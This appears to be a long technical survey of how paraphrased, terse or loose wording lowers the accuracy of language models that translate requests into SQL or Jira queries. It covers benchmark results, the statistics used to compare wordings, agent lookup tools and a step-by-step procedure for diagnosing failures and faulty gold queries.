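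McNemar's test is a standard way to check whether a paired difference could be due to chance. It uses only the 40 queries whose outcomes differed between the two versions. If wording made no difference, each would be equally likely to succeed in either version, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur about once in 450 tests. Liu and colleagues used the same test to compare two judges on 96 disputed cases. One judge was right 57 times and the other 39 times, which wasn't uneven enough to rule out chance.

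Pairing isn't needed to establish a very large gap. With about 1,250 requests per level, the gap for a single model on Jackal has a standard error of at most 2 points, even if each level contains different queries. Luck in the choice of queries could therefore explain a gap of two or three points, but not one of 50.

Some benchmarks include several paraphrases of each gold query. Results for paraphrases of the same query aren't independent, so the tester should average them for each query before calculating the standard error.

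### Repeated runs as a baseline

In the example, the model got ten queries right only when given the close paraphrase. Those paraphrases may have been clearer than the literal versions, or the difference may be due to chance, since the model's answers to an identical request can vary.

Running each version at least twice shows how much of the variation is random. The literal and paraphrased versions gave different outcomes on 40 of the 400 gold queries, or 10%. If two runs of identical wording differ on 6% of the queries, averaged over the two versions, more than half of those changes would have occurred without any rewording.

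The remaining 4% has a precise meaning. For one gold query, let *p* be the model's chance of success on the literal version and *q* its chance on the paraphrase. If the runs are independent, one run of each version gives different outcomes with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Two runs of the same version do so with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*) or 2*q*(1 − *q*), which average *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*). Subtracting this average gives:

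$$\big[p(1-q) + q(1-p)\big] - \big[p(1-p) + q(1-q)\big] = (p-q)^2$$

The average of (*p* − *q*)² over the gold queries is therefore 0.04, and its square root is 0.2. Rewording raises or lowers the chance of success by about 20 points on a typical query, although average accuracy falls by only 5 points. The absolute gap alone would greatly understate the model's sensitivity to wording.

Random variation makes the absolute gap less precise but doesn't bias it. It lowers the share of gold queries that are correct at every level, however. If a model had a 90% chance of getting any version right, regardless of wording, it would get all four versions of a query right only 66% of the time. The fair comparison for that measure is the share of queries the model gets right in all four runs of the same wording.

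### Changes in the structure of queries

Rewording a question can also change the structure of the query. In the GPT-5-mini experiment mentioned in the first section, *SQLStructEval* generated ten queries for each wording of 200 Spider questions, standardised details such as spacing and table aliases, and found the most common structure for each wording. It repeated the procedure with the original questions but listed the schema's tables or columns in a different order.

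| Model | Pairs of wordings with different main structures | Pairs of schema orders with different main structures | Questions where a paraphrase changed the main structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 67.2% | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50.7% | 27.3% | 77.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34.5% | 19.2% | 51.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 21.3% | 10.5% | 39.5% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 10.6% | 4.3% | 19.5% |

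The table omits two Claude models because *SQLStructEval* gives identical figures for them throughout both experiments. The two models' results differ in the paper's other tests, so one set of figures was probably copied by mistake.

These percentages include random variation, because the researchers generated only one batch of ten queries per wording. Suppose a model uses one structure 55% of the time and another 45%. Two batches of ten from the same wording would then have different main structures in about 47% of cases, if a coin toss settles ties. GPT-5-mini spreads its answers over more structures than the other models, so its 90% is probably inflated the most.

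The schema experiment is a partial substitute for the missing baseline. Random variation affects both experiments, but every model changed the main structure of its query more often when the question was reworded than when the schema was reordered. Some of the changes must therefore come from the wording.

A query often stays correct when its structure changes. Asked for the number of singers in each country, one model wrote `COUNT(*)` for one wording and `COUNT(Singer_ID)` for another, and both were right. On 35% of the questions in Spider's development set, GPT-5-mini got at least eight of ten queries right, and the correct queries had more than one structure. The paraphrase experiment measured only structure, so it can't show whether accuracy fell.

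Changes in structure can still show a tester where to look for coincidental passes. For the question about minimum horsepower, one generated query returns every car with the minimum, while the gold query returns only one. Both give the same result on Spider's database. If a paraphrase makes a model switch from one form to the other, the tester can add a second car with that minimum horsepower and check which result correctly answers the request.

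## What the scores have shown

Rewording a request has lowered models' accuracy by anywhere from zero to more than 80 percentage points. The smallest losses came from experiments that replaced a few names or rearranged sentences, and the largest from requests that avoided the database's terms or left out information. Apart from one 2023 result, all the scores below date from 2025 and 2026, and newer models have come out since. The scores are therefore better evidence of which changes in wording matter than of how accurately today's best models handle them.

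### From literal to loose requests in Jira

In 2025, Frank and colleagues gave 23 models about 1,250 requests at each of Jackal's four levels. The table shows execution accuracy for some of those models and the average for all 23.

| Model | Literal | Close paraphrase, with context | Terse | Loose paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.1% | 86.0% | 34.5% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.3% | 82.3% | 31.1% | 19.7% |
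| GPT-4o | 97.1% | 85.1% | 32.6% | 20.9% |
| OpenAI o3 | 92.3% | 85.6% | 35.7% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5 | 93.5% | 84.1% | 33.0% | 22.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.1% | 79.9% | 23.6% | 16.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.7% | 43.3% | 8.6% | 5.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 40.1% | 27.7% | 5.5% | 3.1% |
| Average of 23 models | 89.3% | 74.2% | 26.4% | 17.1% |

The paper's abstract gives higher figures of 99.3%, 86.0%, 35.7% and 22.7%. These are the best scores at each level, and no model achieved more than one of them. The abstract lists them just after Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score, so a reader could easily mistake them for that model's results.

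GPT-5 had the best score on loose paraphrases, but 13 models beat it on literal requests. That lead is not secure, since Claude Opus 4.1 scored 21.9% and the sampling error on each score is about one point. GPT-5's literal ranking is more surprising, and one possible reason for it is the odd wording of Jackal's literal versions. A model that takes "less than or equal to 90 days ago" in its everyday sense, instead of copying it, will choose the wrong operator. This is only a guess, because Frank and colleagues don't report which literal requests each model failed.

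The strong models have very similar scores on the harder levels. Eighteen of the 23 models exceeded 90% on literal requests, and all 18 scored between 16% and 23% on loose paraphrases. GPT-5 is much stronger than GPT-4o on most benchmarks, but it scored less than two points higher on loose paraphrases and less than half a point higher on terse requests. If the difficulty were mainly in understanding English, a better model should have gained more. The pattern fits a limit that all the models share, such as missing information in the request or the prompt, or a gold query that rejects reasonable answers. In a 2026 follow-up, Murali and colleagues traced the largest group of failures on loose paraphrases to a convention of the dataset, which supports the last explanation for at least some requests.

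But missing conditions can't explain every failure on terse requests. Frank and colleagues found that models' queries for these requests were especially likely to return no issues. If a request omits a condition, a faithful translation returns everything the gold query does, and usually more. A model whose query returns nothing has probably added a condition or chosen a wrong field or value.

The weakest models appear to have the smallest gaps only because they had so little accuracy to lose. Mixtral 8x7B lost 37 percentage points between literal requests and loose paraphrases, compared with 78 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that was 92% of Mixtral's accuracy on literal requests and 78% of Gemini's. Many of the small models' queries did not run.

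### When the model does not know the query language

Lyu and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case of the same problem. They tested models on 2,783 questions in Cypher and in the newer languages GQL and SQL/PGQ, which appear less often in training data. In each cell below, the first number is accuracy when the prompt contains only the schema and the question, and the second is accuracy with three worked examples added.

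| Model | Cypher | GQL | SQL/PGQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.2% → 57.6% | 45.8% → 58.2% | 2.9% → 50.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 53.3% → 55.3% | 46.2% → 54.9% | 1.5% → 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 51.5% → 54.0% | 48.4% → 53.6% | 0.2% → 50.6% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 53.8% → 55.3% | 46.9% → 54.8% | 0.0% → 20.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.9% → 50.2% | 45.3% → 51.1% | 0.0% → 27.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.0% → 49.1% | 40.3% → 45.4% | 0.0% → 16.2% |

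Without examples in the prompt, only 5.4% of Qwen3.7-Max's SQL/PGQ queries were grammatical. Three examples raised that share to 96.2%. A tester who compared two wordings without examples would find no gap, because the model would fail both, and might mistake this for robustness to wording. A wording test in a query language unfamiliar to the model therefore needs examples in the prompt or some training on the language first. Lyu and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on their data, which raised its SQL/PGQ accuracy from zero to 40.1%.

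Every model ran without extended reasoning, so these scores may understate what the same models can do when they work through a problem before answering.

### New names and missing facts

Lyu and colleagues compared levels of wording only for GQL and only for two models, Qwen3.7-Max with three examples and the trained version of Qwen3-8B. Accuracy varied with the subject area of the database, so the table gives the lowest and highest results.

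| Wording | Qwen3.7-Max | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic (names the parts of the graph) | 72–93% | 56–74% |
| Business (states an analytical goal), with a note supplying missing facts | 19.5–36.4% | 15.9–24.0% |
| Business, without the note | 3.6–9.7% | 3.6–6.8% |

Accuracy at the logical level, which keeps the logic but drops the technical terms, fell in between. On the benchmark's original questions, Qwen3.7-Max scored 54.8% overall with the same three examples. It scored higher on syntactic requests in every subject area, so it could write many of the queries it got wrong when people or models asked for them in more ordinary terms.

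In the alias test, by contrast, Lyu and colleagues replaced names from the schema with synonyms, such as "client" for `Customer`, and the accuracy of Qwen3.7-Max fell by an average of only 1.26 percentage points. The results for individual databases were uneven:

| Database | Original names | Synonyms | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 41.2% | 42.9% | +1.7 |
| IT assets | 44.8% | 44.7% | −0.2 |
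| Geography | 48.8% | 45.9% | −2.9 |
| Manufacturing parts lists | 39.9% | 39.3% | −0.7 |
| Manufacturing production | 60.6% | 55.2% | −5.3 |
| Twitter | 47.3% | 45.7% | −1.7 |

The alias test used no worked examples, unlike the test of levels. But examples raised accuracy on the original GQL questions by only about eight points, so this difference can't explain much of the contrast.

The contrast suggests that new names do little harm when the rest of the request stays complete and precise. Business-level requests change far more and often omit a value or a threshold. Adding a note that supplies such facts raised the accuracy of Qwen3.7-Max by at least ten points in every subject area, but its accuracy was still at least 35 points lower than at the syntactic level. The notes may not be sufficient, because the prompt for writing them limited them to 50 words. Some business-level requests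 also ask a different question from the gold query, as in the earlier example about company trends, and a short note can't correct that.

The two models' scores support this reading. Qwen3.7-Max was clearly better on syntactic requests, but its advantage almost disappeared on business requests without notes. On manufacturing parts lists, it scored 5.8%, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B scored 6.8%. As in Jackal, the stronger model did little better where the request may not have contained enough information.

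The 1.26-point loss probably understates the loss when users choose their own words. The researchers required each synonym to stay close to the original name, and they told the language model that proposed synonyms to keep common words such as "name", "amount" and "status" if a replacement would sound awkward or change the meaning. The model that rewrote the questions could also skip a synonym that didn't fit the sentence. Many questions may therefore have changed very little.

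People's own paraphrases can stray much further from the original request. In *Text-to-SQL Oriented to the Process Mining Domain*, Yamate, Neubauer and colleagues (2025) collected 205 human-written requests about the records of a business process, such as the handling of travel expenses, and 1,450 human-written paraphrases of them. In one paraphrase, a question about how many times the resource "Thomas" performed an activity became a question about "the workload of the employee Thomas".

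Yamate and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, and scored the English requests by comparing the structure of its queries with that of the gold queries. The model's queries matched for 39.7% of the original requests and 31.7% of the paraphrases that the scoring program could handle. Most of this eight-point loss comes from 260 paraphrases written in a business manager's vocabulary, of which the model got 11.5% right. Without requests of that kind, the scores are 40.8% and 37.8%, a loss of three points. Comparing structures rejects some correct queries, and a word like "workload" is vaguer than a count of activities. Still, the result suggests that switching to the users' own vocabulary harms accuracy more than other rewording does, and that tests using closely matched synonyms miss much of the effect.

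*GLARE* (2026) tests synonyms and missing words separately on a small system that translates questions about explanations of a machine-learning model into SQL. The system uses Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned for the task. Replacing words with synonyms didn't lower its accuracy, but dropping words at random reduced it to 42.6%. Some of the shortened requests had lost words that no system could have recovered. The system was trained for the narrow range of questions it covers, so its resistance to synonyms may not carry over to larger databases.

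### Paraphrases written from SQL queries

In 2025, Safarzadeh and colleagues tested a less drastic change than Jackal's loose paraphrases. For each of 1,000 Spider questions, they had a language model write ten new questions from the gold query and its schema, then compared accuracy on the original and new questions.

| Model | Original question | Paraphrases | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79.5% | 69.2% | 10.3 |
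| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.1% | 66.9% | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.4% | 65.2% | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.9% | 42.5% | 20.4 |

Dave and colleagues still used these figures as evidence of weak robustness in their survey of November 2026. They say the method kept table and column names out of the paraphrases. However, the prompt that Safarzadeh and colleagues published contains no such instruction, and they expected paraphrases written from the schema to refer to its elements more explicitly. Most of the paraphrases therefore resemble Jackal's close paraphrases more than its loose ones.

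The smallest model lost twice as much as the largest, but each model answered only paraphrases that it had written itself. A model must understand the gold query to write a faithful question. If Llama 3.1 8B misread more queries than the larger models, it would have written more faulty questions and then been marked wrong even when it translated them correctly. A fairer test would give all four models the same paraphrases. The testers could also have every model answer every other model's paraphrases, which would show how much of the loss depends on the model that wrote them and how much on the model that answers.

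Safarzadeh and colleagues also tested Llama 3.3 70B on BIRD and on FIBEN, a financial database with 41 tables. When their results for different groups of questions are combined, the model's score falls from 55.3% to 53.2% on BIRD and from 41.9% to 38.3% on FIBEN. With only 246 FIBEN questions, the 3.6-point drop there could be due to chance.

The results also vary with the number of joins, the operations that combine rows from different tables. The table gives accuracy on the original questions and the paraphrases, with the number of gold queries in brackets.

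| Joins | Spider | BIRD | FIBEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.3% → 77.8% (612) | 59.5% → 59.7% (247) | |
| 1 | 65.4% → 49.0% (298) | 56.6% → 52.1% (571) | 48.5% → 62.5% (68) |
| 2 | 64.3% → 57.6% (70) | 43.4% → 45.2% (122) | 30.0% → 38.0% (10) |
| 3 | 80.0% → 12.0% (10) | 35.7% → 54.3% (14) | 56.9% → 52.0% (58) |
| 4 | 66.7% → 33.3% (6) | | 36.6% → 28.4% (41) |
| 6 | | | 46.7% → 6.2% (30) |

On Spider, every group lost accuracy, but the loss doesn't grow steadily with the number of joins, and the groups with three or four joins are tiny. On BIRD, the changes were small and went in both directions, except in a group of 14 queries. On FIBEN, accuracy on queries with six joins fell by 40 points, far outside the published margins, although Safarzadeh and colleagues conclude that the differences lie within the margin of error whatever the number of joins. There are only 30 of these six-join queries,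 all on one database, so a single repeated mistake could be responsible.

The small loss on BIRD may reflect how the paraphrases were made rather than a better ability to handle rewording there. The paraphrases come from the gold query, so they can be clearer than a vague original question. They also match the gold query when it is wrong, as Liu and colleagues found it often was in one part of BIRD. In those cases, a good model tends to fail the original question and pass the paraphrase, which hides some of the accuracy lost on other questions.

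About 60% of the accuracy loss on Spider comes from queries that sort their results, although these make up less than a quarter of the total. On the 222 questions whose gold query sorts, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 46.8%. On the other 774, it fell from 77.8% to 72.5%. On BIRD, accuracy on sorted queries rose slightly, from 35.6% to 37.3%.

Faulty paraphrases may explain part of this. Spider's queries often sort results to find a single extreme, such as the school grade with the most students. One paraphrase turned that into a "majority". If other paraphrases of sorted queries make similar changes, the model may have translated them correctly and still been marked wrong. Checking this would require reading a sample of the paraphrases for those 222 queries.

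### Ten wordings or ten attempts

Another of Safarzadeh and colleagues' experiments shows how much success depends on the particular wording. They had GPT-4o mini answer each original Spider question ten times, and then answer ten different paraphrases once each. They compared the two with a measure called Pass@K, the chance that at least one of *K* answers is correct:

$$\mathrm{Pass@}K = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{K}}{\binom{n}{K}}\right]$$

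Here *n* is the number of answers generated for each gold query (ten in this case), and *c* is the number of correct ones. The fraction is the chance that *K* answers drawn at random are all wrong, and the formula averages the result over all the gold queries.

| *K* | Original question, repeated | Different paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.0% | 67.1% |
| 2 | 78.6% | 76.5% |
| 5 | 80.6% | 83.3% |
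| 10 | 81.3% | 84.6% |

A single paraphrase is less likely to succeed than the original question, but with five or ten answers, paraphrases do better than repeats of the original. Between the first row and the last, repeating the original adds about five points, while using paraphrases adds more than 17. For many gold queries, then, the model can write a correct query from some wordings but not from others.

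The Pass@K results don't show that users would do better by rephrasing a question ten times. Pass@K counts a success if any answer is right, but a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which one that is. The model also had access to the gold query, which a user wouldn't have, when it wrote the paraphrases, so some paraphrases may state a detail that the original question leaves unclear.

### When only the sentence changes

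In a pilot for *QO-BENCH*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found almost no effect from rewording questions. *QO-BENCH* tests whether systems can answer database-style questions from news articles, such as which companies made acquisitions in two particular years. For the pilot, the researchers selected 90 questions, five from each of 18 templates, and had GPT-5.5 rewrite them with a substantially different sentence structure. The rewrites had to keep dates, company identifiers, event types and people's roles exactly the same, and automatic and manual checks confirmed that they did.

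The score was recall, the share of the correct items that the system's answer contained. Recall moved from 48.0% to 48.8% when the answering model, Qwen3.6-27B, received the relevant articles directly, and from 13.1% to 15.8% when the system had to search for them first. Zhang and colleagues consider both changes no larger than the normal variation between runs.

With 90 questions, the pilot could easily miss a loss of a few points. Some categories contain only 10 or 15 questions, so the 11.7-point gain on simple filtering questions in the search condition could come from two questions. Most of the test concerns reading articles, not writing queries. The benchmark does include a system that extracts the events into a database and queries them with SQL. But that system fills in a prepared query for each template without using the wording of the question, so rewording a question can't change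 its results.

Even so, the pilot's result is consistent with the control group result in Dr.Spider (2023), where the best model lost only 1.3 points. Both experiments kept the important names and values, and sentence structure mattered little in either.

### Whether the ranking of models holds

A company choosing a model may care more about which model does best than about the exact scores. If rewording the requests lowered every model's accuracy by about the same amount, a benchmark with one wording per query would still rank the models correctly.

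The most thorough test of this used multiple-choice questions rather than queries. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of almost 53,000 questions from six general benchmarks, then tested 34 models. On MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, 28 models did worse when the wording varied, five stayed about the same and one improved. Across the benchmarks, rewording led the models to give at least two different answers to between 15% and 30% of questions.

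The ranking hardly changed, however. Lunardi and colleagues compared the order of the models on the original and reworded questions using Kendall's τ:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Here *n* is the number of models, *C* is the number of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, and *D* is the number they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings have a τ of 1, and reversed ones have a τ of −1. On all six benchmarks τ was above 0.9, so fewer than about one pair in 20 changed order.

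The models' ranking stayed stable partly because they differed so much in ability. Their average accuracy ranged from 24%, roughly what guessing would achieve with four options, to 87%, and models that far apart rarely swap ranks. The paraphrases were also ordinary questions much like the originals, so the test compared neighbouring levels of wording at most.

The Spider results show the same stability on a small scale. Only GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B changed places, and they had been 0.3 points apart on the original questions. Each model answered paraphrases it had written itself, so even that swap may reflect how they wrote the paraphrases.

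In Jackal, rankings are much less stable between distant levels. Calculating τ from Frank and colleagues' published scores gives these results:

| Rankings compared | Pairs in opposite orders | τ |
|---|---|---|
| Close and loose paraphrases, all 23 models | 41 of 253 | 0.66 |
| Literal requests and loose paraphrases, all 23 models | 91 of 253 | 0.27 |
| Literal requests and loose paraphrases, the 18 models above 90% on literal requests | 90 of 153 | −0.20 |

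Among the 18 strongest models on literal requests, those with higher literal scores tended to score slightly lower on loose paraphrases. Many of the scores are too close for the exact order to mean much, and random error alone would push the rank correlation τ towards zero. But the table gives no reason to expect the best of these models on literal requests to be the best on loose paraphrases too. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, came fourth on literal requests and 18th on loose paraphrases.

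Consistency alone is not enough to choose a model, because a consistent model can be inaccurate. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, Lunardi and colleagues found that the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.51. Among larger models, the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.79. A model that always chooses the first option is perfectly consistent, whatever the correct answer is. *GLARE* includes a similar case, in which a program that only matches fixed patterns of words gave the same result across paraphrases in 95.0% of tests, compared with 94.1% for the fine-tuned language model.

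Lunardi and colleagues suspect that models did better on some original questions because they had seen them in training. Slightly more models lost accuracy on older benchmarks when questions were paraphrased, but with only six benchmarks the trend was not statistically significant. *SPENCE* (2026) uses paraphrases to look for the same problem in SQL benchmarks. If memorised wording raises some models' scores more than others', the ranking could be unfair even when the loss of accuracy is stable.

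The terse scores are the most relevant for a company whose users write terse requests. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini tied for the highest terse score in 2025, at 35.7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model on literal requests, scored 31.1% on terse ones.

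## Finding out why a version fails and what repairs it

A company that knows its model fails most terse requests still doesn't know what to fix, because a failure has at least five possible causes that need different repairs.

| Cause | Example in Jira | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | "Stale new features" omits the 90-day limit | Ask the user |
| Unknown stored value | The prompt doesn't list the component "Core: Containers and Algorithms" | Look the value up |
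| Wrong field | The model searches the version with the fix instead of the version with the bug | Explain the fields better |
| Arbitrary choice in the gold query | The request mentions crashes, and the gold query searches only the title | Correct the benchmark |
| True misreading | The model loses the "not" in "haven't been updated" | Use a better model or train this one |

*Agentic Jackal*, the 2026 follow-up to Jackal, provides experimental evidence on several of these causes. Murali and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 Jackal requests, 250 at each level. Each model answered every request once in a single pass, as in the original study, and once as an agent that could use Jira while it worked.

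### The agent loop and the lookup tool

The agent handles a request in a loop:

1. The model reads the request and the schema and drafts a JQL query.
2. It sends the query to a search tool, which runs it on the live Jira installation.
3. The tool returns the matching issues and their number, or an error message that points to the invalid clause.
4. The model revises the query and runs it again, or accepts it by replying without calling a tool.
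5. If the model is still going after 25 steps, or about 12 rounds of tool calls, the program stops it and records a failure.

An error message helps the model correct its syntax, and an empty result suggests that a value doesn't exist or a condition is too strict. But many wrong queries still return results. If a user asks about version 6.5, a search for bugs found in that version and a search for bugs fixed in it may both look successful.

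The second tool, JiraAnchor, finds stored values. It works as follows:

1. The model supplies the name of a field, a phrase from the request and, if it likes, the projects to search.
2. JiraAnchor fetches every distinct value of that field from Jira.
3. It compares the embedding of the phrase with the embedding of each value, using cosine similarity.
4. It returns the ten closest values with their exact spelling.
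5. The model chooses one and puts it in the query.

One request asked for tasks in the QTBUG project "that focus on string handling and Unicode support". Claude Opus 4.6 searched for the two ideas separately among the project's 214 components. For string handling, the correct component, "Core: QString and Unicode", ranked fourth, with a similarity of 0.336, behind "GUI: Text handling". For Unicode support it ranked first, with 0.490. "GUI: Text handling" also appeared in both lists, but the model judged that "Core: QString and Unicode" best fitted the two ideas together, and it got the right result. It would have failed if it had taken the top match for string handling.

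### A small gain from the agent and a large one from lookup

The complete agent, with both tools, raised average accuracy from 62.5% to 64.4%. Seven models improved and two got slightly worse. Gemini 3 Flash gained 8.2 percentage points, while the other eight models gained an average of only 1.2. Accuracy rose most on terse requests, by 3.9 points, followed by literal versions (2.3), loose paraphrases (1.3) and close paraphrases (0.3). The average time per request rose from about 5 to 32 seconds, and the number of tokens (pieces of text a model processes) rose about fifteenfold.

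Even this gain can't all be credited to the tools, because the agent also had a longer prompt. The prompt explained, for example, how the affected version differs from the fix version (the release in which a correction is due), and it gave a procedure for choosing between an issue's title and its description. A third condition, with the new prompt but no tools, would have separated these effects. The models also made only 1.3 tool calls per request on average, so they usually ran one query and accepted the result.

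A second experiment tested lookup more directly. Murali and colleagues wrote 217 new loose paraphrases, each for a gold query that names a project and one value of a component or version field. The agent answered them with and without JiraAnchor, and had the search tool both times.

| Field | Without lookup | With lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Component (73 requests) | 16.9% | 66.2% |
| Affected version (72) | 66.2% | 75.9% |
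| Fix version (72) | 63.1% | 73.0% |
| All 217 requests | 48.7% | 71.7% |

The difference between fields makes sense because a loose paraphrase usually keeps part of a version's name but may share no words with a component's name.

The size of the gain is less certain, because when the researchers removed JiraAnchor, they also changed the instruction about values to "use exact value from user query". This is a poor instruction when the request describes a component without naming it, so a neutral one might have produced a higher baseline. Without the tool, Claude Opus 4.6 still scored 42.5% on components, about twice the next-best model's score, so models can sometimes find a value by other means.

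Lookup also introduced mistakes. It sometimes returned "4.7" when the gold query needed "4.7.0", or replaced a value the user had already given exactly. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 79% to 71% on fix versions. An agent could avoid some of these mistakes by first checking whether the user's words match a stored value.

The gains differ so much between the two experiments partly because every request in the second depends on a component or version name. Most of Jackal's 15 fields hold dates, text or short lists of values that the prompt already contains.

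### Comparing scores from different years

The 2026 scores can't be compared with the 2025 scores to measure progress. In a single pass, GPT-4o scored 58.9% on the 5,000 requests Frank and colleagues used in 2025, and 64.3% on the 1,000 Murali and colleagues used in 2026 with the original prompt. GPT-5 Mini rose from 57.8% to 61.6%. On the same 1,000 requests, GPT-4o scored 63.4% as an agent with tools, 0.9 points lower than without them. Comparing that agent score with the 2025 score would wrongly suggest that the tools added 4.5 points.

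The difference of 5.4 points for GPT-4o is about three standard errors, so it probably isn't due to luck in choosing the requests. The newer set is supposed to have the same mix of clauses and fields, but its literal versions average 17.8 words instead of 22.6, and its loose paraphrases 16.6 instead of 20.2. The 2026 study also ran queries on the live installation, while the earlier one used a snapshot. Either difference might have contributed to the gap, and so might changes that a provider makes to a model without renaming it. Measuring the effect of a repair therefore requires a comparison on the same requests, data and date.

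### What the remaining failures had in common

Murali and colleagues read failures of the agent and sorted them into six categories. The table gives each category's share of the failures at the two hardest levels. The middle column converts the shares for terse requests into percentage points of accuracy.

| Category | Share of terse failures | Points of terse accuracy | Share of loose failures |
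|---|---|---|---|
| Issue type or text search ("bugs") | 20% | 10.5 | 41% |
| Title or description | 31% | 16.3 | 19% |
| Affected version or fix version | 7% | 3.7 | 8% |
| Missing condition | 12% | 6.3 | 6% |
| Agent error, such as a malformed query | 8% | 4.2 | 4% |
| Other | 22% | 11.6 | 22% |

The first three categories make up 58% of terse failures and 68% of loose ones. The agent answered about 47.3% of terse requests correctly, which leaves 52.7 points of failure. The three categories therefore account for

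$$0.58 \times 52.7 \approx 30.6$$

percentage points. If none of these failures had occurred and the requests had no other problems, terse accuracy would have been about 78%. That is an upper limit, since a query with the wrong text field may contain a second mistake.

Murali and colleagues describe all three categories as ambiguities that tools can't resolve, but the categories need different remedies. Two of them come from the odd gold queries described earlier: the "bugs" cases, in which the gold query searches the title for that word, and the choice between title and description. Together they account for about 27 of the 30.6 points, and the right remedy is to correct the gold queries or accept more than one answer. "Version 6.5" is a real ambiguity, because a user could mean either version field and would care which one the assistant chose.

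The calculation depends on how representative the inspected failures were. Murali and colleagues do not report how many they inspected, how they chose them or whether two people agreed on the categories. Nine models given 250 terse requests each would have produced nearly 1,200 failures. If the researchers read a random 50, the 95% margin of error on the 58% would be about 14 points, and the 30.6 could be anywhere from 23 to 38. With 200, the margin would be about 7 points. The true uncertainty is larger because the nine models answered the same requests, so one odd gold query could appear among the failures nine times.

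### A procedure for sorting failures

Comparing a wrong query with the gold query shows where they differ, but not why. A model may search the wrong field because the request is vague, the model misunderstands the schema, or the gold query is odd. To separate these causes, a tester can change one thing at a time and run the request again.

A tester can automate a first pass at grouping failures with a method from *Skeletons Matter* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2025). The method removes the names and values from a query to leave its skeleton, then counts the edits needed to turn one skeleton into another. The paper treats more than two edits as a structural error. Step 4 below is most likely to help if only a value differs, step 5 if only a field differs, and step 3 if a clause is missing.

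1. **Check that the failure is stable.** Run the version five times, and run its literal version as well. If the failure comes and goes, chance is part of the explanation. If the literal version also fails, the model may not know the syntax, or the gold query may be faulty.
2. **Judge the model's query without the gold query.** Show two people who know the database the request, the schema and the model's query. If both would accept the answer, the failure comes from an arbitrary or wrong gold query.
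3. **Restore missing conditions.** Compare the request with the list of conditions made when checking the versions. If one is absent, add it and run the request again. Success points to missing information.
4. **Supply the stored value.** Replace the user's phrase with the exact value, without naming the field. If that works and the prompt did not list the value, the value was unknown. If the prompt did list it, the model misread the phrase.
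5. **Name the field.** If this alone works, the model chose the wrong field. If the reviewers couldn't tell which field the user meant either, count the case as missing information.
6. **Restate the rest plainly.** What remains should be a true misreading, for example of a negation, a comparison or the grouping of clauses. Rewording "haven't been updated in 90 days" as "last updated at least 90 days ago" can confirm it.

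Checking the gold query comes before trying hints because steps 3 to 5 all assume that the query is right. Telling a model to search the title for "bug" will make it pass, but that doesn't mean it chose the wrong field earlier.

Hints can also overlap. Supplying the value "Core: QString and Unicode" also reveals the field, because the value is so clearly a component. The tester should therefore try each hint alone and then both together, and record two causes if only the combination works. Because answers vary between runs, the hinted request needs as many runs as the original, and a rise from one success in five to two is weak evidence that the hint helped.

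Take the loose paraphrase "Large-scale tasks that haven't been changed in the last three months", and suppose a model writes:

`issuetype = Task AND updated <= -90d`

The model's query differs from the gold query only in the issue type. If both reviewers accept Task as a reading of "large-scale tasks", the wording is at fault and the builder should repair it. If both say the phrase must mean epics, the model misread it. Looking up values wouldn't help in either case, because the model already had the list of issue types.

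Evidence from SQL benchmarks supports checking the gold query early. For *GBV-SQL* (2025), three graduate students reviewed every question in Spider's development set that the paper's system had failed. They found errors in the question or gold query in 183 cases, leaving 37 genuine model failures. They also found 62 such errors among the questions the system had passed. A tester who inspects only failures will miss the errors among the passes, and every correction will raise the score.

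An automatic reviewer can reduce the work of checking gold queries, but people should check the errors it reports. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, an agent ran its own queries to check each gold query, and experts then reviewed what it had flagged. They confirmed 83% of its reports on a sample of BIRD and 89% on Spider 2.0-Snow, a benchmark based on business databases. After further manual checks, the researchers found errors in 52.8% of the sampled BIRD examples and 62.8% of the Spider 2.0-Snow examples.

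Some failures belong in none of the five groups. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) also lists faults in the schema and the grading method. It also describes questions the database can't answer, such as how many products a company has discontinued when no column records that. The researchers dropped these questions, which is better than counting every answer to them as a misreading.

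### Keeping the question fixed and changing the schema

In *Same Data, Different Schemas*, Kanchinadam, Menachery and Deshpande (2026) did the reverse of a wording test by keeping the questions fixed and changing the database schema. They generated ten schemas from one description of a social media service, all holding the same data. One schema might keep every kind of account in a single table, while another has separate tables for creators, streamers and subscribers. Four models wrote SQL for the same 15 questions on each schema. The researchers repeated the experiment with a retail database and, in some cases, newer models.

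Since the data were the same, the answers should have been too. The table shows how often a model's answers agreed between two schemas.

| Model family | Social media | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 81.6% | 88.7% |
| Claude | 67.8% | 82.2% |
| GPT | 43.6% | 69.3% |
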